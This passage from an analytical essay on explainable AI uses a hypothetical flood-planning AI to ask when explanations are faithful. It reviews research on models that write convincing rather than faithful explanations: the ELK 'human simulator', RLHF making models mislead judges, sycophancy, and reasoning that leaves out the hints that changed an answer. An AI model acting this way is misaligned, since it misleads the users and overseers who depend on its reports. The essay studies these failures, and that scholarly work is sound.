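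The courts thus lead Maclure to the opposite conclusion from Babic and colleagues. Courts require a judge to publish reasons, not to reveal her psychology, which seems to favour Babic and colleagues. But publishing reasons also changes how people later behave. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give a reason for a decision often then regulate their own behaviour to live up to it. An official who has told one household that low ground is the reason will find it awkward to spare the next house on equally low ground, so the reason shapes later decisions even if it was an afterthought. AI explanation systems lack this feature. If a separate program cites low ground as the reason, the planner still bases its later decisions on the drains.

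In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters argues that explanations of opaque systems can provide public justificatory reasons, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people.

Lazar wants the powerful to make "the right decision for the right reasons". Proper procedures should protect people from wrong decisions and from decisions that are right only by accident. Lazar argues that if people don't know what process produced a decision, they must assign a substantial probability to its being unreliable.

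This matters where the age of the drains is a poor guide to whether the ground is low. Suppose a fire destroyed part of the town fifty years ago, and the builders who replaced it laid new drains on low ground. The planner will leave the families living there in the path of the flood. Suppose also that an old estate on a hill has drains as old as any in the valley. The planner will order its residents out unnecessarily. The page about low ground is a good account of why this household should move, but anyone who took it as a description of how the planner decides would expect the right decision in both of the other places.

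Muralidharan and Savulescu could answer that an auditor with a map would soon notice. That seems right, since anyone can measure the height of a street and check whether the government applies its stated reason consistently. But this answer works only if the auditor can apply the reason without the planner's help.

### What has to be explainable

Researchers have not agreed on how much of this an organisation must provide. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of thirty-four publications on clinical AI, found no consensus on whether explainability is necessary, and no trend over time.

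Da Silva, a legal scholar, thinks that Maclure's demand fails on either of two readings. If it means that people must know how the AI works, it faces familiar difficulties. The most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain, and medicine has long relied on drugs such as lithium without knowing exactly how they work. If it instead means that people are owed reasons why a system is in use at all, defenders of opaque AI would accept it. Regulators, hospitals and funding bodies already give such reasons after clinical trials and reviews of safety and cost, and they can do so for a system that nobody understands.

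Da Silva imagines a medical tool that keeps performing well on new and varied groups of patients, although an analysis of its inputs gives a very odd account of what drives it. He would keep the tool on the market and start researching the oddity. This is sensible, at least for the lower-risk tools he mainly defends. In the valley, it would mean keeping the planner while someone investigated the drains, which should lead them to the stream beds.

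His two readings cover how the planner works and why the government uses it, but the household might also reasonably ask why this order is right for this house. Approval for the planner in general doesn't answer that. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, also prefers to justify systems as a whole, because citizens can then challenge how those systems share out benefits and burdens. This would help the valley's residents argue about which streets the government should sacrifice, but not about whether the planner is wrong about one house.

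Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they mostly stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. Buijsman expects good explanations to help people see when to defer, though he admits that the explanation tools tested so far have made little difference. To contest a decision, people also need to know the reasoning behind it, since they may accept all the facts and still reject the argument.

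Buijsman proposes that the final decision must be explainable, even if the AI is not. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the final diagnosis to the doctor, who can explain it entirely from the test results. In another example, a health insurer lets an AI system approve straightforward claims and sends all the others to an employee, who judges them without its help, so anyone whose claim is rejected can ask a person why.

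This arrangement largely closes the gap between process and reasons, because the person who decides relies on the considerations they later give. The same arrangement could be tried in the valley, with the planner recommending where to survey the ground and a panel of engineers deciding who has to move. But the planner would still influence the outcome by choosing what the panel looked at, and it might be much better than any engineer at the final judgement, which was the point of using it. The insurer's design is also a poor fit because approving a claim by mistake costs the company money, whereas a family wrongly told that it may stay could drown.

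### When citizens cannot check the reasons

Suppose now that the planner's reasoning is superhuman. It has two long arguments for moving people, one based on the shape of the riverbed and the other on the drains, and nobody in the valley can follow either unaided. Suppose also, generously, that floods have since tested a thousand of its orders. Of the 800 based on the riverbed argument, 97 per cent were right, compared with 70 per cent of the 200 based on the drains. That makes 916 right orders, so a household that knows only the overall record should be about 92 per cent confident that its own order is right.

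Suppose a separate program writes the pages and can make an equally convincing riverbed argument for every order, right or wrong. A household that finds its page convincing should remain 92 per cent confident that the order is right, because the page would have been just as convincing if the order were wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that any attempt to justify a wrong decision must contain some mistake of fact or reasoning, which readers can catch. If readers caught the mistakes in three-quarters of the pages for the 84 wrong orders, only 21 of those pages would still convince them, and a convincing page would raise their confidence to 98 per cent (916 out of 937). But all of that improvement depends on readers catching mistakes, and a superhuman writer may leave mistakes that ordinary readers cannot catch.

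If the household learns instead which argument led to its order, its confidence should rise to 97 per cent for the riverbed argument or fall to 70 per cent for the drains argument. The household doesn't need to understand either argument to use this evidence, because each track record comes from orders based on that reasoning. An argument that somebody composes afterwards has no such record, since no order ever depended on it.

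Appeal courts treat trial judges in much the same way. They can check a trial judge's legal reasons for themselves, so it hardly matters how the judge arrived at them. But they usually defer to the judge on whether a witness was telling the truth, because the judge watched the witness speak. That deference would make no sense if the judge had not paid attention to the testimony, however good the written opinion was.

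A faithful account of the process can also reveal mistakes that people can recognise. The household may be unable to follow the planner's argument, but it would notice if the planner had used measurements taken before the council raised the street.

Knowing what drove the decision adds little once somebody has properly checked the reasons. The soundness of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it or how they found it. Knowing what drove the decision also helps little where the reasoning has no track record, as with the fairness of sacrificing some people's homes for other people's safety. If the household learns that the planner really did trade homes against lives at a certain rate, it knows what to object to but has no more evidence that the rate is right.

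The planner's reasoning may itself be flawed. If its training rewarded orders that human reviewers found convincing, the reasoning that drives its decisions may be better at convincing people than at predicting floods. A page that described this reasoning faithfully would pass on its errors. The household would also need some assurance that the stated reasoning drove the order, because measurements on existing models show that their stated reasoning often omits factors that influenced their outputs.

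So the household has good reason to want a page that is faithful to both the process and the reasons. In the original case, the page would mention the old drains, the low ground and the stream beds that connect them. This would address the complaint that accounts of the process give people only meaningless proxies, and the household could check the connection against an old map. With superhuman reasoning, the connection may be as hard to follow as the rest of the reasoning. Sarkar (2022) describes explanations of a model's process as lossy compression, which has to discard more as the model grows. A single page can therefore be faithful to only a small part of the planner's reasoning, and somebody has to choose which part.

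## What makes a short explanation faithful

Suppose the valley has 1,000 households and the planner orders 200 to move. Of these, 150 are at high risk of flooding. The other 50 are at moderate risk, and the planner chose them because they are cheap to compensate. The remaining 250 moderate-risk households and all 550 low-risk households may stay. No single compensation cutoff separates the moderate-risk households that must move from those that may stay, because the planner's cutoff for each home depends on dozens of other facts.

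The government could explain these orders on one page in several ways. A risk page would read, "Households at high risk of flooding have to move." A cost page would add, "So do households at moderate risk whose homes would cost less than £200,000 to compensate." That figure is roughly the planner's typical limit, but the rule misses 10 of the 50 and wrongly implies that 60 other households have to move. The government could also just print the 200 addresses.

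Anyone who used the risk page to predict the planner's decisions would be right about 950 households, or 95 per cent, and wrong about every one of the 50. With the cost page they would be right about 930, or 93 per cent, and the 70 errors would be scattered across the valley. Fidelity is usually measured as the share of a system's decisions that an explanation reproduces. By that measure the risk page beats the cost page, and the list of addresses beats both with 100 per cent, although it explains nothing. But only the cost page shows that the state is moving some families because their homes are cheap, which is what people in the valley would most want to argue about.

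### Simplified models of a model

Some critics would reject both the risk page and the cost page because neither describes what the planner really computes. They make the same objection to tools such as LIME, and *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) sets out their argument. LIME's simple formula computes something different from the original system, and it sometimes gives a different answer. The critics conclude that an explanation with both faults probably gives people no significant understanding, only a rationalization, which one group of them calls "fool's gold".

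Fleisher grants that the tools have both faults but denies that they make the tools useless, because good scientific models have them too, including the game-theory models of cooperation that Potochnik defends. Fleisher thinks LIME can help people understand in the same way. LIME uses a formula simple enough to follow, indicates which features made no difference, and hides some real causes so that people can see the pattern they asked about.

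This defence shows that an explanation can be wrong in places and still be legitimate, but a bad explanation can also be simple and hide some causes. In *SIDEs*, Emily Sullivan looks for a way to tell legitimate explanations from bad ones. Her example of a bad idealization is a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute, RIVM. To save on computing, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The shortcut did not last, because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms instead of motorways.

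The problem with the Dutch model was that it was wrong about the question people were using it to decide. Falsehood alone wasn't the problem, since the ideal gas law is also false. The risk page has the same defect as the Dutch model. It makes fewer errors than the cost page, 50 rather than 70, but all 50 involve the households with the most to complain about.

### Sullivan's three rules

Sullivan asks researchers to decide what an explanation is for before picking a test that suits that purpose. She derives three possible tests from Strevens's idea that an idealization may distort anything except difference-makers. In the formulas below, *b* is the decision of the original black-box system and *e* is the decision the explanation implies.

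Her map rule requires the two to agree for every possible input *x*:

b(x) = e(x) for all x

Her elimination rule concerns the factors that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Call the set of those factors *I*, and the full set of inputs *X*. Removing any group of factors *Y* that belongs to *I* must leave the system's decision as it was:

b(X − Y) = b(X) for all Y ⊂ I

Her prob rule relaxes either of the others, requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold *t*:

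P(the rule holds for x) > t for all x

Neither the risk page nor the cost page satisfies the map rule. If the government relaxed the rule, treated the probability as a share of households and set the threshold at 94 per cent, the risk page would pass and the cost page would fail. The list of addresses matches the planner's answer for every existing household but has no entry for a house built next year. People also usually want to know the reasons behind an answer, and Sullivan makes the related complaint about the map rule that two systems can agree on every output for quite different reasons.

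The elimination rule gives a different result, partly because it can be applied to a single decision. For example, the risk page treats the cost of compensating one of the 50 households as irrelevant, but if the planner had no cost figures and assumed that every home was expensive, that household would stay. The risk page therefore fails for that household's order. The cost page passes for 40 of the 50, because those homes are cheap enough to fall below the planner's typical limit whatever the other facts are.

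The result of the test, however, depends on how a factor is removed. A planner without cost figures has to assume some cost for each home. If it assumed that every home cost nothing, it would order all 300 moderate-risk households to move. The 50 original orders would stay the same, so the risk page would fail the test only for the 250 neighbours who had been allowed to stay. An explanation that called every factor relevant would always pass, because there would be nothing to remove, but it would be no shorter than the full reasoning.

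Sullivan judges, from other people's experiments, that the leading tools fail these tests. In one study, the best explanation method agreed with the original system about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. That fails the map rule, and she doubts that even 80 per cent is good enough for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision. Other researchers built systems for which LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, produced explanations that didn't show the most important feature. Sullivan takes this to suggest that the tools don't reliably satisfy the elimination rule, though she knew of no experiment that tested it directly. Because an explanation can agree with a system most of the time without showing what drives its decisions, she suggests that a good one may have to satisfy both rules.

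She is only slightly less critical of counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have reversed a decision. Somebody has to choose which change to mention, so these explanations can mislead even if, as their defenders point out, they come from the system itself and so cannot be false. One of the 50 households would have stayed if its flood risk had been low or if its home had been expensive. A letter that mentioned only flood risk would be true, but it would hide the effect of the home's price, as the risk page does.

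### Predicting decisions in changed cases

Researchers can also test whether people who read an explanation can predict what the system would decide in related cases. If they can, the explanation is counterfactually simulatable. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too.

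They measured two things. Precision is the share of related questions on which the reader's prediction *h* matches the model's actual output *o*, counting only the set *C* of questions that the explanation allows the reader to answer:

precision = (number of questions x in C for which h(x) = o(x)) / (number of questions in C)

Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it settles a wider variety of cases. Precision was about 80 per cent across yes-or-no questions. In one inconsistent pair of answers, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then denied that it was hard to find pork belly. Chen and colleagues, who reported these results, also observe that a printout of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader. The household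 is in much the same position with the planner's full reasoning.

A reader might have guessed most of those answers anyway. Later studies therefore ask for two predictions. In the procedure that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out, the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then sees the same material with the explanation added. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score, the normalized simulatability gain:

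NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the most an explanation could have improved readers' predictions. A score of 1 means readers now predict everything correctly, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative score means it misled them.

Without an explanation, someone who guessed that every household in the valley could stay would be right 80 per cent of the time. The risk page raises this to 95 per cent, for a score of 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The cost page scores 0.13/0.20, or 0.65. The risk page therefore still scores higher on the more sophisticated measure, as long as the questions are about the valley as it is.

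The 250 moderate-risk households that may stay would all have to move if compensation for each home were only £50,000, since that is below any limit the planner uses. If asked whether each household would have to move in that case, someone with only the risk page would get all 250 answers wrong, and someone with the cost page would get them all right. The table gives the number of correct answers for this question and three others.

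| Question | Risk page | List of addresses | Cost page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this household have to move? (all 1,000) | 950 | 1,000 | 930 |
| The same question, for the 200 households that do | 150 | 200 | 190 |
| Would it have to move if its flood risk were high? (the 850 not at high risk) | 850 | No answer | 850 |
| Would it have to move if its home cost £50,000 to compensate? (the 250 at moderate risk that may stay) | 0 | No answer | 250 |

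Without anyone cheating, an examiner could find the risk page perfect by asking only about flood risk, or worthless by asking only about cost.

### What the tests have found

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other AI models tried to predict the tested models' answers. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with scores between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanation improved them by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. This is modest evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders cannot work out from their answers.

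Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the related case wrong. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle fits the first decision but leaves out the victims' sex, which seems to have made the difference, just as the risk page leaves out cost.

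The scores varied by subject, from 0.06 for moral dilemmas to 0.43 for diabetes. That is not encouraging for a planner that trades homes against safety, since that trade is closer to a moral dilemma than to a diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues also warn that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of such a test depends on which questions are asked. Changing one fact at a time misses how facts interact, and inserting random words produces cases that never occur. If a changed case is too remote, the test measures something else. For example, a reader told that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because it weighs two grams cannot say how the model would compare a pea with a dollar bill without knowing the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. The team therefore took its changed cases from real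 records that differed from the original in at most two respects.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to seven kinds of follow-up question. Explanations raised overall accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but raised people's confidence a good deal more. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had altered the question. With 100 questions of each kind, differences that small could be chance. The score also depends on the reader. AI judges gained much more than people did, and the weaker of the two judges gained about twice as much as the stronger one, which could already predict many of the answers.

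AI judges are cheaper than people, but they may not use the explanation at all. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of simpler systems that sort texts into classes, such as biographies by profession. On several sets of texts, the judges matched the system more than 70 per cent of the time when they had seen only the names of the classes, apparently by solving the task themselves. Two explanation methods received the same average score on the same group of professions, although one described the system's "dentist" class with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" and the other with words like "Professor" and "Faculty".

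One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that judges need the explanation to know what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that only named the class behind each label, and it beat every real method. Similarly, the list of addresses would win in the valley because it gives away the answers without describing how the planner reached them. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every test and over-sampling the cases where the system makes mistakes, since a judge who only knows the right answer will fail on those.

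### Changing first or simplifying first

Simulatability tests cover only a sample of questions. The theory of causal abstraction gives the conditions under which a simple account would be right about every question of a certain kind.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses cholesterol to illustrate the problem. Researchers once thought that total cholesterol in the blood affected the risk of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it increased the risk and others found the opposite. The total combines LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects. The effect of raising total cholesterol is therefore undefined until someone specifies which kind rises. Temperature is a better simplification, because the molecules of a gas can move in countless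 ways at the same temperature and the differences don't matter for predicting pressure.

A page that gave each home a single figure for flood risk could have the same fault as total cholesterol, which combines types of cholesterol that affect heart disease differently. Suppose the planner moves people who would drown if a river bank burst, but not people whose cellars would fill slowly from below. If a household asks what would happen if its risk were halved, the answer depends on which kind of flood it means.

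Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, state the requirement as an equation. Let M_L be the detailed model and M_H the simple one. Let *u* stand for the background circumstances, and X ← x for a change that sets some factor *X* to the value *x*. The function τ translates detailed states into simple terms, while τ_U does the same for the circumstances and ω for the change:

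τ(M_L(u, X ← x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(X ← x))

On the left, we make the change in the detailed model, work out what follows, and then simplify the result. On the right, we first simplify the circumstances and the change, then work out what follows in the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes give the same answer for all circumstances and every permitted change.

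This definition depends heavily on which changes are permitted. Some changes are meaningless in simple terms. Beckers and colleagues doubt, for example, that anyone could change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines a strong abstraction as one that handles every change its own terms can express. It also gives an example that fails this standard but is a sensible and useful abstraction once certain changes are ruled out.

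A faithful abstraction is a simpler model that gives the same answers as the full reasoning to a stated class of what-if questions. If the only permitted changes are setting a household's flood risk to high or to low, the risk page is a faithful abstraction for all 1,000 households. It is no longer one if people may also ask about cost. The cost page gives the right answer when the cost changes a lot, but not always when a small change takes it across £200,000. We can't say which page is more faithful, or interpret a fidelity score, without specifying which questions the explanation has to answer correctly.

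Beckers and colleagues expect most abstractions to be approximate. For instance, climate scientists reduce wind speeds and sea temperatures across the Pacific to a few states, such as El Niño, and the simple model predicts roughly what the detailed one does. The household could accept a page that was approximate in this sense, provided the errors were small and did not all affect one kind of home.

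### When the translation does the work

Researchers now use the same idea to test whether a neural network follows a particular procedure. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the network and the procedure should behave alike when someone interferes with them. For example, a network that adds 27 and 64 to get 91 may carry a one. If it does, some part of its internal state should record the carry. A researcher can replace that part with the corresponding part from the sum 18 plus 11, which has no carry. If the network then answers 81, the researcher has evidence that it carries ones.

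But first the researcher has to decide which part of the network's state counts as the carry. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses that a network implements a procedure only relative to such a choice, called an alignment. Researchers usually let a computer search for the alignment, and a flexible enough search can find one for almost any procedure.

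*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment between a network's internal states and a procedure's steps can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network counts as implementing any procedure for its task. The main reason is that a network's internal state usually preserves all the information in its input. A powerful enough alignment can use this information to run the procedure itself, and then choose an internal state that makes the network produce the right output.

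The proof shows only that such a translation exists, but the researchers also found some in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Their translations matched a procedure for this task perfectly, even in untrained models with random settings.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only simple translations isn't enough to make an explanation faithful. Its translations are linear, about as simple as researchers use, and one appeared to find the carry in a model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Removing the part of the model's state that supposedly held the carry reduced accuracy only to 98.8 per cent. The translation had connected a pattern that differed between sums with and without a carry to an unrelated pattern that could push the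 answer up or down by ten. The model could probably add without using either. The removal test is not conclusive, because networks sometimes make up for missing parts, and the paper defines "unrelated" only informally. But its conclusion seems right that a faithful account must match the model's behaviour when researchers interfere with the model, and that this match is not sufficient.

The valley's pages involve a translation too. Both rely on the phrase "high risk of flooding", and the planner decides which homes count as high, moderate or low risk. All its superhuman reasoning about rivers may lie in that sorting. The cost page could perfectly summarize what the planner does with its risk grades and still leave a household unable to tell why its home got the grade it did. If the planner could redefine "high risk" for each home, even the risk page would fit every order, because the planner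 could give all 200 households that label. The phrase can explain something only if its meaning stays fixed and someone other than the planner can apply it at least some of the time.

### Length and error

A longer page can answer more questions. Suppose a sentence about road access would cut the cost page's errors from 70 to 40, and another about the number of residents would cut them to 25. Each further sentence would probably correct fewer errors than the last, and removing every error might take the full reasoning. The government has to decide how much to include, and that decision determines which households the page gets wrong.

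Some reasoning cannot be shortened much. Suppose a decision depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a home. These facts allow about a million possible homes (2²⁰), and most of the possible rules for deciding about them have no pattern that would let them be stated more briefly. Stating such a rule exactly would take about as much space as a table listing the decision for each possible home. By a standard result of information theory, accepting a wrong answer for one possible home in twenty would shorten the table by only about 29 per cent.

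Floods do follow patterns. Water runs downhill and neighbouring houses flood together, so a planner that had found no patterns would predict floods badly. But the planner's patterns might be numerous, or they might be simple to state but take very long to work through. A one-page rule is a poor summary if applying it to a single house takes a year of arithmetic.

Fleisher observes that explanation tools have to be imperfect, because if a simple model reproduced all of a complicated system's decisions, nobody would need the complicated system. This argument applies only to a page that tries to replace the planner, not to one that answers a narrower set of questions. The cost page can be right that cheap homes are at greater risk of an order, even though nobody could use it to run the valley.

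If no short page can answer every question that matters, the government could answer only questions about a single home. It might tell a household: "Your home is at moderate risk and would cost £140,000 to compensate. If it would cost more than £190,000, you could stay." This explanation could be exactly right even if no general rule is. But the household could not use it to find out whether the planner had applied the same standard to its neighbours, which is one of the things Lazar thinks citizens need to know.

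The government could also publish the errors. It has the planner's decisions, so it can compare them with the cost page and list the 70 addresses where the two disagree. Those households would at least know that the page does not account for their case. Doing the same for what-if questions is harder because there are so many, and a list of only the easy ones would reassure people more than it should.

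The more drastic option is for the government to use the cost page as its rule and move exactly the households the page describes. The page would then be perfectly faithful to how the government applied its risk grades and costs, because the government would have applied them by no other rule. Ten households that the planner would have moved would stay, and 60 that it would have left alone would go. Fleisher reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models often match complicated ones in accuracy, and where that is true, little would be lost by the switch. But the switch would be a terrible choice if the planner had picked those ten households because of a danger that no simple rule could express.

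## Explanations that convince without being faithful

Comparing pages with the planner's reasoning is slow and expensive. The government could much more cheaply count how many households accept their pages without appealing, and train the system that writes the pages to raise that number. The system would then learn to write whatever households accept. Those pages will often be faithful, but the training doesn't require them to be.

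### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why human judges may be unable to train a system to be faithful. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by searching through sequences of actions, many of them too complicated for people to follow. For each sequence, a predictor works out what the vault's camera would show, and people approve the sequences whose footage looks good. But some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks good.

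To predict the footage, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the thief will tamper with the camera. So the owners add a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the predictor has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on easy cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope its answers will stay truthful in hard ones.

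Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator estimates what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. In easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters answer correctly. If a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

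Training scores a reporter *r* by comparing its answer to each question *x* with the answer *h(x)* that a human judge gave:

loss(r) = share of training questions for which r(x) ≠ h(x)

The simulator always answers h(x), so its loss is zero. The translator gives the true answer, so its loss is the share of questions the judges got wrong. If the judges make 30 mistakes in 1,000 questions, the translator's loss is 3%. More careful judges can shrink this gap, to zero if they make no mistakes, but they can't make the translator's loss lower than the simulator's.

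The system that writes the valley's pages could be either a translator or a simulator. Suppose the planner's order for one street rests on a shaky guess about the riverbed. A translator would write that on the page. A simulator would write whatever a reviewer would think the reason was, perhaps that the street is low. The two would write the same pages for every order the reviewers understood, and the reviewers could have trained the system reliably only on those orders.

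Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They reject any training strategy if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows only that high marks from human judges are no evidence against a simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses trying to favor the translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A simulator could also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would vary a great deal without being any more honest.

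### Choosing what to leave out

A page can mislead without containing anything false, unlike a reporter that says the diamond is safe when it has gone. If twelve considerations bear on an order, seven for it and five against, and the page has room for four, there are 495 ways to fill it. All of these pages are true, but 35 mention nothing against the order. A system rewarded for acceptance could learn to prefer those 35 without inventing anything.

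Even mild selection for persuasiveness can have a large effect. Suppose the system writes ten drafts for each household. Nine are faithful and would each convince 60 per cent of readers, and the tenth is misleading but would convince 80 per cent. A draft picked at random would be faithful nine times out of ten, but picking the most convincing draft would always give the misleading one.

Good intentions would not be enough either. An honest writer still has to guess which facts the household will need, and a wrong guess doesn't show on the page. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) distinguishes between unintentional deception, which arises from a method's limits or readers' biases, and deception by fabrication or concealment. In the grey area between the two, people know about a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. Officials would be in this grey area if they noticed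 that the most successful drafts never mentioned compensation costs and kept using those drafts.

### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward stands in for people's ratings of the model's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They trained small models of the time to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human judges had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

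Training raised the judges' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were correct. In one version of the story task, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The judges reported that the trained model picked out or made up supporting evidence. The programs it wrote were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests people tried.

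Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The automated judge that assigned rewards in the story task was never given the story. The model in training was given only a short extract, which in about 87 per cent of cases did not contain the answer. When they reran one version of the task with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and that this has happened in real products.

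The original experiment is therefore a weak test of ordinary training. But a judge who has not read the story is in much the same position as a household that cannot follow the planner's reasoning. When the critics reran the experiment with the newer model but again without the full stories, the model learned to do little better than guess, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. This suggests that training with a judge who cannot check the answers does little to make a model more accurate, but may not always teach it to mislead.

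Warmth, like approval, can have drawbacks. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models were less reliable and more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they wanted to hear.

### What models leave out of their stated reasoning

Sycophancy is a convenient test of whether models report their real reasons, because researchers can remove the user's opinion and ask again. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a user asked a model whether it was wrong not to tip when collecting a takeaway. The model answered no in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added "I think the author is in the wrong", it answered yes in 4 of 5. A faithful explanation of the second answer would have to mention the user's opinion.

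Yanda Chen and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download and run. He put 498 questions to each, with six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model it had given the same answer before. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them, ranging from 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such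 as a stolen answer key (79 per cent), and least often acknowledged the supposed earlier answer (36 per cent). A model's size made little difference to how often it acknowledged hints.

By a rough keyword count, about 87 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 29 per cent of the final answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, which may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most things. But the household will receive something much more like the final answer than the reasoning, so the figure for final answers is more relevant.

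These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the texts. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 70, 74 and 83 per cent. For the professor's hint, one method gave 97 per cent and another 54. The first mostly counted any mention of the professor, while the second checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by another. The difference between the 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and Young's 75 per cent for the same model is therefore not evidence that it improved, particularly as Young's hints were also more explicit. But on every measure, models often fail to mention something that changed their answer.

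### What readers make of explanations

Readers can also misunderstand a faithful record of reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They took reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, choosing the influential sentence from four options. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Even on the questions where readers agreed most, the most popular choice was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

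In one problem, a man called James runs 60-metre sprints, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that led to this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model goes on to something else. Most of us would instead pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

This is a narrow test. The distance is also in the original question, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted one mention. The deletion therefore does not show that the distance was unimportant. The test also concerns what the model wrote next, not why it reached its final answer. Still, people who read such a text as they would a colleague's notes will often be wrong about how its parts depend on one another.

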